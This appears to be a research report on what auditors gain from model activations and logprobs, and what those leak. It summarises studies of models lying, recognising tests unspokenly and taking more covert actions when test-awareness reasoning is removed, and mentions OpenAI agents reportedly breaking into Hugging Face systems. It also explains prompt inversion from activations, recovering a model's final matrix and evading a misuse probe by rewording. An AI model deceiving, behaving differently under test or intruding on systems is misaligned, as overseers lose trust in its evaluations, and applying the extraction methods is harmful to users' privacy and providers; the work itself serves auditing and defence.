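Ordinary customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral can't get a model's activations, and most would have no use for them. The people who ask for them are mainly auditors, who want to know things the text may not show, such as whether a reply is a lie or whether a model behaves well only during tests. Activations can help answer some of these questions, but an attacker can often use them to recover the text that produced them, and they reveal a good deal about the model's design.

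### Whether a model's answers are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's answers will miss important problems. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. They can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

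With full access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, study which parts produce a behaviour, or fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters. Three contributors to the paper worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from the access the paper recommends.

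In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because a system's answers show how it behaves in practice, the same tests work on models of any design, and the company risks less than it would with deeper access. They did not settle which audits need deeper access.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor. Goyal and colleagues cite one in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. In another, lie detectors that read activations performed only slightly better than detectors without access to them.

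### Three audits with different amounts of access

To measure what deeper access adds, Goyal, Cen and Ho then trained probes to carry out three audits. They varied each probe's depth of access to the model, the number of queries it could use and its size.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor measuring it should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

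In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Suppose an auditor asks about an applicant whom the bank's model would reject. The bank finds a similar applicant whom the model would approve and reports that result instead.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three substituted answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the substituted answer scores higher in five of the six substituted-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

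Probes that saw only the model's prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries they had, because an approval looks the same whichever applicant receives it. Adding the logit raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The final average was only about 0.69, although it includes probes that had very little data.

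The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. A developer can easily flip a prediction but would have a harder time inventing several layers of activations that fit both the query and the false answer.

### What one layer adds to lie detection

The third audit used four open-weight language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system message told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got that statement right when it had not. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system message.

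The probe had only this text at the lowest level of access. It then received eight numbers summarising the reply's logprobs, followed by activations from up to six depths, starting near the output.

| What the auditor had | AUROC | Lies caught if 1% of honest replies cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer | 0.98 | 72% |
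| 3,000 transcripts, all six layers | 0.99 | 83% |
| The same, tested on new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

The last column is an estimate, not a result from the study. It assumes that each probe's scores for lies and for honest replies form two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, if 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the probe at 0.98 would catch 72 of them and the probe at 0.90 would catch 30. Each would also wrongly flag 99 honest replies.

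Activations also reduced the amount of data needed. 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave a slightly better result than 3,000 transcripts without activations. Making the probe 25 times larger helped much less, improving the result by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

Nearly all the benefit of activations came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this kind of audit, a provider could therefore expose only that layer without the auditor losing much.

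That conclusion doesn't hold for every model or task. Probe scores on Mistral's model kept improving with deeper layers. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Gemma. A regulator who tested only Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral's model needs. A provider that exposed only its last layer would make substituted answers harder to detect, because the first layer also helped detect them.

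The study also doesn't show how well a single middle layer would work, since each level of access included all the previous ones. A provider might prefer to release a middle layer because the last hidden state reveals more about the model's final matrix.

The auditor needed less than a whole layer's activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in the reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. The raw activations for a 100-token reply would come to more than 800,000 numbers per layer in a model with 8,192 numbers per token at each layer.

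### Lies the probe hasn't seen

Goyal and colleagues then tried the finished probes on other kinds of lie. The model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful aim, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

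On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Probes with logprobs but no activations scored highest there. For probes with activations, more training data lowered scores on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028.

The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise an instruction to deceive, which the other lies mostly lacked. On Llama, the fall was smallest for lies about the model's description of itself, where the system message could also tell the model to lie.

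An auditor can therefore use activations to look for a kind of lie they already have examples of, but a good result doesn't rule out other kinds. This also weakens the case for selling customers a general lie score, since they couldn't tell whether a new lie resembled the ones in the training data. For some lies, an auditor may do better with logprobs than with activations, but OpenAI and Google have removed logprobs from their newest models.

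### What outside auditors have been able to use

Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside white-box evaluation of a closed model as of January 2026, and no public report since then appears to describe one that used activations. Outsiders' access can be narrow even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had agreed on seven questions in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

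In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research was still asking companies to let outside evaluators see activations. It argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning trace, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Apollo's best example is Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. If the readings were right, an outsider reading only the trace would have missed most of this awareness. Some readings may have been wrong, since the lie-detection probes show that such tools can do badly on unfamiliar cases.

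Awareness of being tested seems to change a model's behaviour. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo Research found that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning trace, which an ordinary API doesn't give, but they didn't need access to its activations.

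Apollo wants evaluators to get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model is hiding its abilities or recognising tests. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show they don't need it. The second rule would be easier to apply. Under it, a company that cited readings from its own probes as evidence of safety would have to let outsiders take the same readings. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it would benefit from both proposals.

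Secure hardware may eventually make companies more willing to give auditors internal-state readouts. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which UK AISI and Anthropic ran a test inside a secure enclave in under two hours. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, so the trial tested the procedure without putting a secret at risk.

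*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports running a benchmark on a proprietary model close to the frontier, which it calls a first. It reports that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. It leaves hiding the model's internal architecture from evaluators for future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what companies have put into practice.

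### How activations turn back into text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for standard model designs, two different prompts almost never produce the same last hidden state. Before this, people often assumed that nobody could recover a prompt exactly from a model's activations, because activations look nothing like text and some steps inside a model seem to discard information.

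Their proof concerns the parameter values for which two different prompts would have matching hidden states. The distance between the states is a smooth function of the parameters, and it isn't zero everywhere, because at least one setting separates the prompts. A function of this kind can equal zero only on an extremely thin set of values, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Random starting parameters have no chance of falling in that set, and the proof shows that ordinary training doesn't move them into it. About five billion comparisons among 100,000 real prompts turned up no match.

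Recovering the prompt therefore has one correct answer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the remaining problem is to compute it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues use the fact that a model processes text from left to right, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point.

An attacker with a copy of the model and the activations for "She fed the cat" can recover the text one token at a time. The attacker runs possible first tokens through the copy until one produces the first set of activations, which identifies "She". The attacker then tries "She" followed by each possible second token to find "fed", and repeats this for the remaining tokens. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, whereas guessing the whole text at once could take Vᵀ.

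A search that uses gradients to choose likely tokens is much faster than trying tokens at random. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, while the random search took more than an hour. On compressed versions of two larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters), it recovered every 10-token prompt after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token.

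The method needs the model's parameters and the activations at every position. Customers of a closed provider don't have the parameters, but *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker may not need them. The attacker sends their own texts to the model, collects the activations and trains a second model to translate activations into text. On prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the recovered tokens scored 81.6 out of 100 for overlap with the real ones.

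With access to the model's parameters, Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the activations of Llama 3's middle layer, with a score of 86.88. None of the long prompts they recovered was perfect, but a few wrong words do little to protect a patient's privacy when the symptoms are still readable.

They also compared layers of Llama 2 on prompts of up to 63 tokens. For each layer, the table gives the attack that recovered the most prompts word for word.

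| Source of the recovered prompt | Prompts recovered exactly | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 of 32 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Layer 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |
| Text output only (an earlier method) | 16.2% | 75.9 |

By these figures, the last layer is the safest to release, and it leaked less than the model's written output did. But that probably reflects the limits of the attack. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the layer still contains the information, and their own method took only slightly longer on deep layers.

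Other studies suggest that releasing fewer activations gives limited protection. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) recovered 88.4% of tokens in its hardest test, in which the attacker had the model's parameters. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a prompt's meaning, rather than its exact words, from a single hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

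Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including lowering the precision of the activations and adding two kinds of noise to them. None stopped the attack that works without the model's parameters unless it also made the model much less useful.

### Whose text leaks

The privacy risk depends on who wrote the prompt. An auditor who writes test questions learns nothing by recovering them from the model's activations. Dong and colleagues instead consider an auditor who monitors customers' conversations, stores the activations and decodes them later. A provider can avoid that risk by letting auditors read activations only for their own prompts.

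A model may process text that the auditor or customer didn't write. A developer's hidden system message comes before the user's question, so a readout of every position would include the message's activations. Recovering the message from logprobs takes a great many requests and often fails, but these activations could expose it much more directly. The model also computes activations for each token of a hidden reasoning trace, so a provider that withholds traces would have to withhold the activations at those positions too.

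An auditor who keeps customers' activations on a laptop is in practice keeping their conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues want the law to protect stored activations in the same way as the prompts that produced them. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's parameters aren't personal data, but that argument is about training data and doesn't cover what a user has just typed.

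### What activations reveal about the model

Carlini and colleagues needed hundreds of dollars' worth of requests to find the size of each GPT-3.5 model's hidden state. A customer with access to raw activations could find it by counting the numbers in one response.

If the readout covers every layer, the customer can count the layers too. For a standard design with L layers and a hidden state of h numbers, a common approximation for the number of parameters is

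N ≈ 12 × L × h².

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which gives an estimate of about 6.4 billion parameters, close to the actual 6.74 billion. This estimate doesn't work for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, but a competitor would still learn their basic dimensions. Exposing only one layer would hide the number of layers but still reveal the size of the hidden state.

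The last hidden state is especially revealing if the customer can also get logits. Logits alone give an attacker only a scrambled version of the final matrix W, but activations make it possible to recover W itself. If A holds h independent hidden states, one per column, and Z holds the logits for the same prompts, then Z = W · A, and the attacker can calculate

W = Z · A⁻¹.

Top-20 logprobs would make this slower, since each response covers few tokens. A provider that wants to offer both logprobs and internal-state readouts would do better to expose a middle layer than the last one.

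Activations can also show where a model came from. Dong and colleagues found that a modified open-weight model's activations stay close to those of the original, so an outsider can recognise its family. An auditor could use this to check a company's claim that it built its own model. The company might reasonably not want competitors to have the same information.

Once attackers have identified the original model, they can train a copy of it until the copy's activations resemble the target's. Dong and colleagues propose this as a way to decode prompts, but didn't test whether the copy gained the target's abilities. Training on activations might make distillation more efficient, because each token supplies thousands of numbers to imitate. But Nie and colleagues found that written answers were enough to transfer nearly all of a narrow skill, so it is unclear how much activations would add.

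### Raw activations, probes and scores

A provider can choose how much of this information to release. The table assumes that the recipient isn't allowed to change anything inside the model.

| What the provider returns | What an auditor can do | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer and position | Test new ideas, train any probe | Prompt text, hidden messages, width and depth |
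| Activations from one layer | Most lie detection; less use against substituted answers | Prompt text and width |
| One compressed average per reply | Train probes like those in the lie-detection audit | Perhaps the gist of the text; not width or depth |
| Scores from an auditor's probe, run by the provider | Test a specific idea | Little per score, but more with every new probe |
| One score per reply from the provider's probe | Check for a known problem | Very little about text or design |
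| One average over a whole test | Compare models or versions | Almost nothing about a single prompt |

The compressed average looks like a good compromise, because probes that used such averages scored as high as 0.98 on familiar lies. It hides the model's width if the provider does the compression, and it removes the position-by-position record that exact recovery relies on. But nobody in these studies tried to decode it, so a provider should test whether it can be decoded before offering it.

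Scores reveal far less. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, too few to identify even one token from a vocabulary of 128,000. But an auditor who can run unlimited probes could rebuild the activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_h a_h.

Each new set of probe weights gives another equation about the same activations. With 4,096 independent probes and precise scores, an auditor could solve for all 4,096 numbers in one of Llama 3 8B's hidden states. To prevent this, a provider could round the scores and limit how many probes an auditor runs on any one text.

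Small readouts are also harder to check. A dishonest company could return the score for a different reply, and the auditor would have little reason to suspect a single plausible number. Raw activations are harder to fake because the auditor can check them for inconsistencies. An auditor who gets only scores needs another way to verify which model produced them, such as a secure enclave that records what it ran.

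If the provider runs only its own probes, the auditor can't look for a problem that the provider overlooked or would rather not find. Letting auditors supply their own probes solves this, but they also need examples to train them on, and the training would have to happen on the provider's servers if the activations can't leave them.

If a provider shows probe scores to ordinary customers and uses the same probe to detect misuse, an attacker could keep rewording a request until the score looked harmless. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators who learn the weaknesses of a company's safety classifiers. Changing activations can weaken a model's safeguards, so permission to read activations shouldn't include permission to change them.

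### A remote service for open-weight models

Researchers can already read activations remotely from large open-weight models. Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in partnership with the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Users register for a free API key and install NNsight, a Python package. NDIF hosts several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, all open for public use.

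To see what Llama computes at layer 16 for "She fed the", a researcher writes a few lines of code naming the layer and the result to save. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that NNsight turns this code into an "intervention graph", a description of the experiment that is separate from the running model. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the experiment on a copy of the model that is already loaded in memory and shared by many users, then returns the result.

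The main benefit is access to hardware. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. With NDIF, a student can study such a model without owning the machines to run it, as long as the service has it loaded.

NDIF is opt-in in the sense used for commercial interfaces, since users get activations only when they request them. The sign-up instructions list no check on who users are or why they want activations. This is reasonable because anyone can download the same models, so the service has no parameters or architecture to protect. Researchers, however, have to trust it with their prompts.

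*NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to study a large model without holding its weights. NNsight lets users read the model's activations, gradients and parameters, and change its computations. A closed provider could also let users send experiments to a model it hosts, but it would have to block most of this access and inspect what each experiment sends back.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface in which secure hardware protects the model, evaluators receive analytical signals instead of parameters, and rules limit how much information can leave. The paper describes the hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

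## What opt-in costs researchers and users

Access restrictions burden honest users to very different degrees. A customer who wants logprobs from GPT-6 Luna has to turn reasoning off and add a parameter to the request. A security company that wants GPT-6 Cyber has to apply and wait for a decision. A customer who wants logprobs from GPT-6.2 can't get them.

An interface that is off costs q[(1 − d)c + db] per user under the earlier formula, where d is the share of those who need the interface but never get it. Removing the interface makes d equal to 1, so the cost becomes qb. The table uses the same invented case as before, in which 5% of users need the interface (q) and lose $300 each without it (b).

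| Restriction | Cost of getting access (c) | Share who never get it (d) | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch | $2 | 1% | $0.25 |
| An application | $100 | 30% | $8.00 |
| Removal | – | 100% | $15.00 |

Most recorded complaints about logprobs concern their removal. Developers ask why a feature stopped working and whether it will return, and nobody in those threads objects to adding a parameter. Studies of what people lose without logprobs also measure the harm from removing them, and an opt-in would avoid nearly all of it.

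### How many answers replace one probability

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would run a certain command, and wants to know how likely it is to answer "yes". Without logprobs, the evaluator has to repeat the question and count the answers. Getting within a margin e of the true probability p, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

answers. If p is near 0.5 and the margin is 0.01, that comes to 0.9604 / 0.0001, or about 9,600 answers. A margin of 0.05 takes about 384, and a margin of 0.10 about 96.

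With logprobs, one request gives the probability directly, but the number can vary between requests because batching and differences between machines slightly change the arithmetic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the logprobs fluctuated around an average. A careful evaluator would therefore average a few requests, which is still far fewer than 9,600.

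An evaluator who wants only a benchmark's average score needs far fewer answers per question than one who wants a precise result for each question, because good luck on one question tends to cancel bad luck on another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates uncertainty due to the choice of questions from uncertainty due to the random sampling of answers. Logprobs remove the second kind, which in the paper's example reduces the variance by two-thirds compared with one sampled answer per question.

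The same reduction follows if the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance and the draws contribute 1/6. With K answers to each of n questions, the standard error of the average score is

√[(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n].

For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this gives the following results.

| Method | Requests | Standard error |
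|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer per question | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| Four sampled answers per question | 4,000 | 1.1 points |
| Ten sampled answers per question | 10,000 | 1.0 points |
| Logprobs | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

An evaluator without token probabilities can get nearly the same precision on a benchmark by sending four to ten times as many requests. Lacking token probabilities is a much greater loss for someone studying a single prompt, such as one that might trigger a dangerous action.

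*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends using token probabilities only for tests in which the model answers without reasoning first. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning it wrote, and different reasoning might have led to a different answer. OpenAI's newest models always reason, so evaluators would still have to sample many answers from them even if OpenAI restored token probabilities.

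### When asking the model for its confidence is enough

The developer who lost logprobs when they moved to GPT-5 mini had a retrieval product, in which a model answers questions using documents the software finds. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the developer also asked for another way to score confidence. The reply explained which models lacked logprobs but didn't suggest a replacement.

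The obvious replacement for token probabilities is to ask the model how sure it is. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested this in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026). They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, classify four sets of texts. On one set, the model stated only eight different confidence levels, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

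This leaves a company few possible cutoffs between answers it accepts and answers it sends to staff. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company would have to move to the next cutoff and reject 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence and averaging over them. Their method reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%, so out of 10,000 texts it would send 1,160 fewer to staff. The 98% target makes this gap look large, because a company satisfied with 97.9% could use the stated confidence and reject only 23.6%.

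The difference is smaller when averaged over all four datasets. In the table, AUROC measures how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. The next column gives the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the company rejects more of the least confident ones. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | Needs logprobs | AUROC | Accuracy while rejecting | Cost |
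|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a confidence score | No | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| Ask for two guesses, each with a score | No | 0.69 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Ask for a score four times and average | No | 0.68 | 0.73 | 6.8 |
| Read the logprob of the label | Yes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Ask for a score and read its digits' logprobs | Yes | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.7 |

Asking the model for two guesses did about as well as the best method that used logprobs, and cost a third more. Simply asking for a confidence score gave a higher AUROC than using the label's logprob.

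Other evidence favours logprobs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for five open-weight models on four sets of questions. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied the text before it when measuring its probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question, below the 0.70 for stated confidence. Their average AUROC rose to 0.76 when the answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

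An API that returns logprobs with an answer gives them in this second position, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to its customers. But Kim and Kang's prompt also asked for the model's confidence. When they read the probabilities after an instruction asking only for a short answer, the advantage over stated confidence almost disappeared. Token probabilities in the original position were also too high on average for every model and dataset.

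Asking a model to state its confidence is often good enough for sorting answers roughly, if the company can check the method on examples it has already labelled. It works less well for setting a precise threshold. It is also a doubtful way to check somebody else's answer, since Kim and Kang found that stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers they supplied from plausible wrong ones.

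A model's stated confidence can't replace token probabilities in research on confidence itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either can be accurate when the other is not. Researchers need access to both to compare them.

Withholding activations limits the same research. Some methods estimate confidence from a model's internal states, but Merdjanovska and colleagues left them out because most widely used APIs don't give the necessary access. This limit is less visible because ordinary customers never had activations, so they don't complain on forums about losing them.

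### Benchmarks that score open and closed models differently

A researcher can score a multiple-choice test without letting the model write anything. The researcher adds each option to the question, reads how likely the model finds it, and counts the likeliest option as the answer. For an option of ℓ tokens, the usual score is

(1/ℓ) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token ℓ)],

where each probability takes the question and the earlier tokens into account. Dividing by ℓ stops long options from losing merely because they are long.

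*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, scores open-weight models using their logits. Closed models' logits aren't available, so it scores those models on the answers they write. Some of the difference in scores between open and closed models may therefore come from the scoring method.

That difference can be large. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For the eight models that allowed both kinds of scoring, the choice of scoring method changed scores by up to 40.9 points. The median change was 2.8 points, which could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

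The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of this comparison because the APIs hid logprobs. Yet forum users had obtained logprobs from GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off. If the researchers could have done the same, this exclusion was partly due to an opt-in that was hard to find.

Scoring every model on written answers would at least treat them alike, but the software can misread those answers. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined, it stopped reading at the first line break. Qwen3.6 began with reasoning, so its answers were recorded as empty and its score fell by 85.9 points.

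Probabilities can also reveal differences between models that right-or-wrong scoring misses. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by the fluctuation in one model's score near the end of training. When they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability of the correct answer, this ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on a school maths test and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a programming test.

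People who train models benefit most, since they use small models to decide how to build large ones. They have access to their own models' probabilities regardless of what an API returns. An outsider testing a finished closed model loses less than these ratios suggest, though the ratios show how much information a right-or-wrong score can leave out.

Researchers who opt in to logprobs may still not get what a benchmark needs. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), logprobs for the most likely tokens are enough to rank answer options and check calibration, but not to measure how well a model predicts an arbitrary text. This limit affected *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which tested whether untrustworthy material influenced agents' choices. The full test needed the probability of an action the researchers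 supplied, but closed APIs gave probabilities only for text the model had generated. The researchers therefore had to ask GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a yes-or-no question, which they considered a weaker test. The other closed models they tried refused the request or returned no usable logprobs.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A provider can change a model without changing its name. This can invalidate a researcher's results or break a developer's software, and they may not know why. Chauvin and colleagues built a test that uses the logprobs of a single token to look for such changes.

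The test sends the letter "x" several times and averages the logprob of each token that might come next. Later it does the same again and computes

S = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|),

where a and b are the earlier and later averages for each of n tokens. To find out whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test mixes the two sets of responses, splits them at random many times and recalculates S. If few of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the model or its servers have probably changed. On small open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of further training.

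A text-only test needs far more data. The first three rows of the table come from that study, and the last two come from a study of text-only tests that some of the same researchers published about two months later. Costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices. AUROC measures how well each test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones. The two studies used somewhat different models and changes, so small differences between their results mean little.

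| Test | What it reads | Yearly cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Comparison of written answers | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Border inputs | First word of each answer | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Comparison of written answers at temperature 0 | Text | $67 | 0.88 |

In 2025, losing logprobs therefore made monitoring about a thousand times more expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduced this factor to about 16 by using "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

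If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three requests will all return the same one a quarter of the time by chance. Using a single prompt would therefore cause many false alarms. The test uses five prompts, and if they behave independently, all five will seem to have lost an answer by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

Almost any customer can afford this method at $2.20 a year, but it doesn't work everywhere. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 inexpensive services they tried. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was invisible. The method also needs a low temperature. OpenAI's newest models hide their reasoning and don't let customers set the temperature, so this substitute probably doesn't work on the models that have lost logprobs.

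Both methods have found apparent changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used logprobs to monitor 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on company-hosted open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 services. They couldn't confirm what had happened, since two of the companies they asked refused to give details and two didn't reply. The border-input test found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

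There is no sign in this evidence that OpenAI secretly changed its models, which suggests that its customers have mainly lost the ability to check for such changes. But a provider can also fail to notice its own faults. In 2025, errors in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside monitor might have detected the problem earlier, although a fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect.

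Deliberate substitution is harder still to detect from text. A dishonest provider could save money by running a quantised copy of a model, which stores its parameters less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish original models' text from that of their quantised copies. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, since a quantised copy gives the same name as the original. Logprobs gave stronger evidence where a provider returned them.

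Better text-only tests exist for open-weight models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one designed to catch quantised copies and to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. An auditor can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the provider's. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6.2, so customers checking a closed model depend more on what its API returns.

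### What identity checks cost honest applicants

Vetting could restore access to people who need an interface, but only if they pass. OpenAI's organisation verification offers some evidence of what can go wrong. OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 for advanced models and some extra features, including reasoning summaries. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that applicants need a valid government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and that one ID can't verify several organisations at once.

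The common reasons OpenAI lists for failed verification include a blurry photo, an expired document and details that don't match the account. The consequences of such ordinary mistakes can be disproportionate. On the company's forum, ryanlldridge reported that OpenAI rejected a screen capture of an ID, submitted instead of a photo, and then said verification wasn't available to the organisation. A reply said that a rejected organisation may become ineligible to try again.

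A solo developer from Taiwan described a similar problem in *Requesting Staff Assistance*. The developer's national ID was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked the application. The developer had a passport with a matching English name but no way to submit it, and support's replies seemed automated.

Another developer, in *Organization could not be verified*, tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success. In a different thread with the same title, one applicant passed after OpenAI staff reset the process, but had also invited a second account to the organisation and used it for the verification. If the second account was what worked, the check was keeping out honest people who followed the instructions, while anyone who thought to use another account could get around it.

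Country rules exclude people regardless of what they have done. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in Russia. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether people with Russian IDs could pass verification. A contributor found that Persona's system recognised the Russian internal passport, but that OpenAI's help page didn't settle the question. A Russian researcher living in Berlin might have to apply to find out, and a failed attempt could lock the account.

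These are individual reports, mostly from people who had run into problems. They don't show what share of applicants OpenAI rejects or how long a typical decision takes, and the company's page on failures gives neither figure. The reports also concern a mostly automated check, so they may understate the delay when staff also have to assess a research plan.

Researchers who want data from large online platforms face fuller vetting under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so a platform cannot choose only friendly researchers. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The first condition would exclude the solo developer from Taiwan. A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable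 data.

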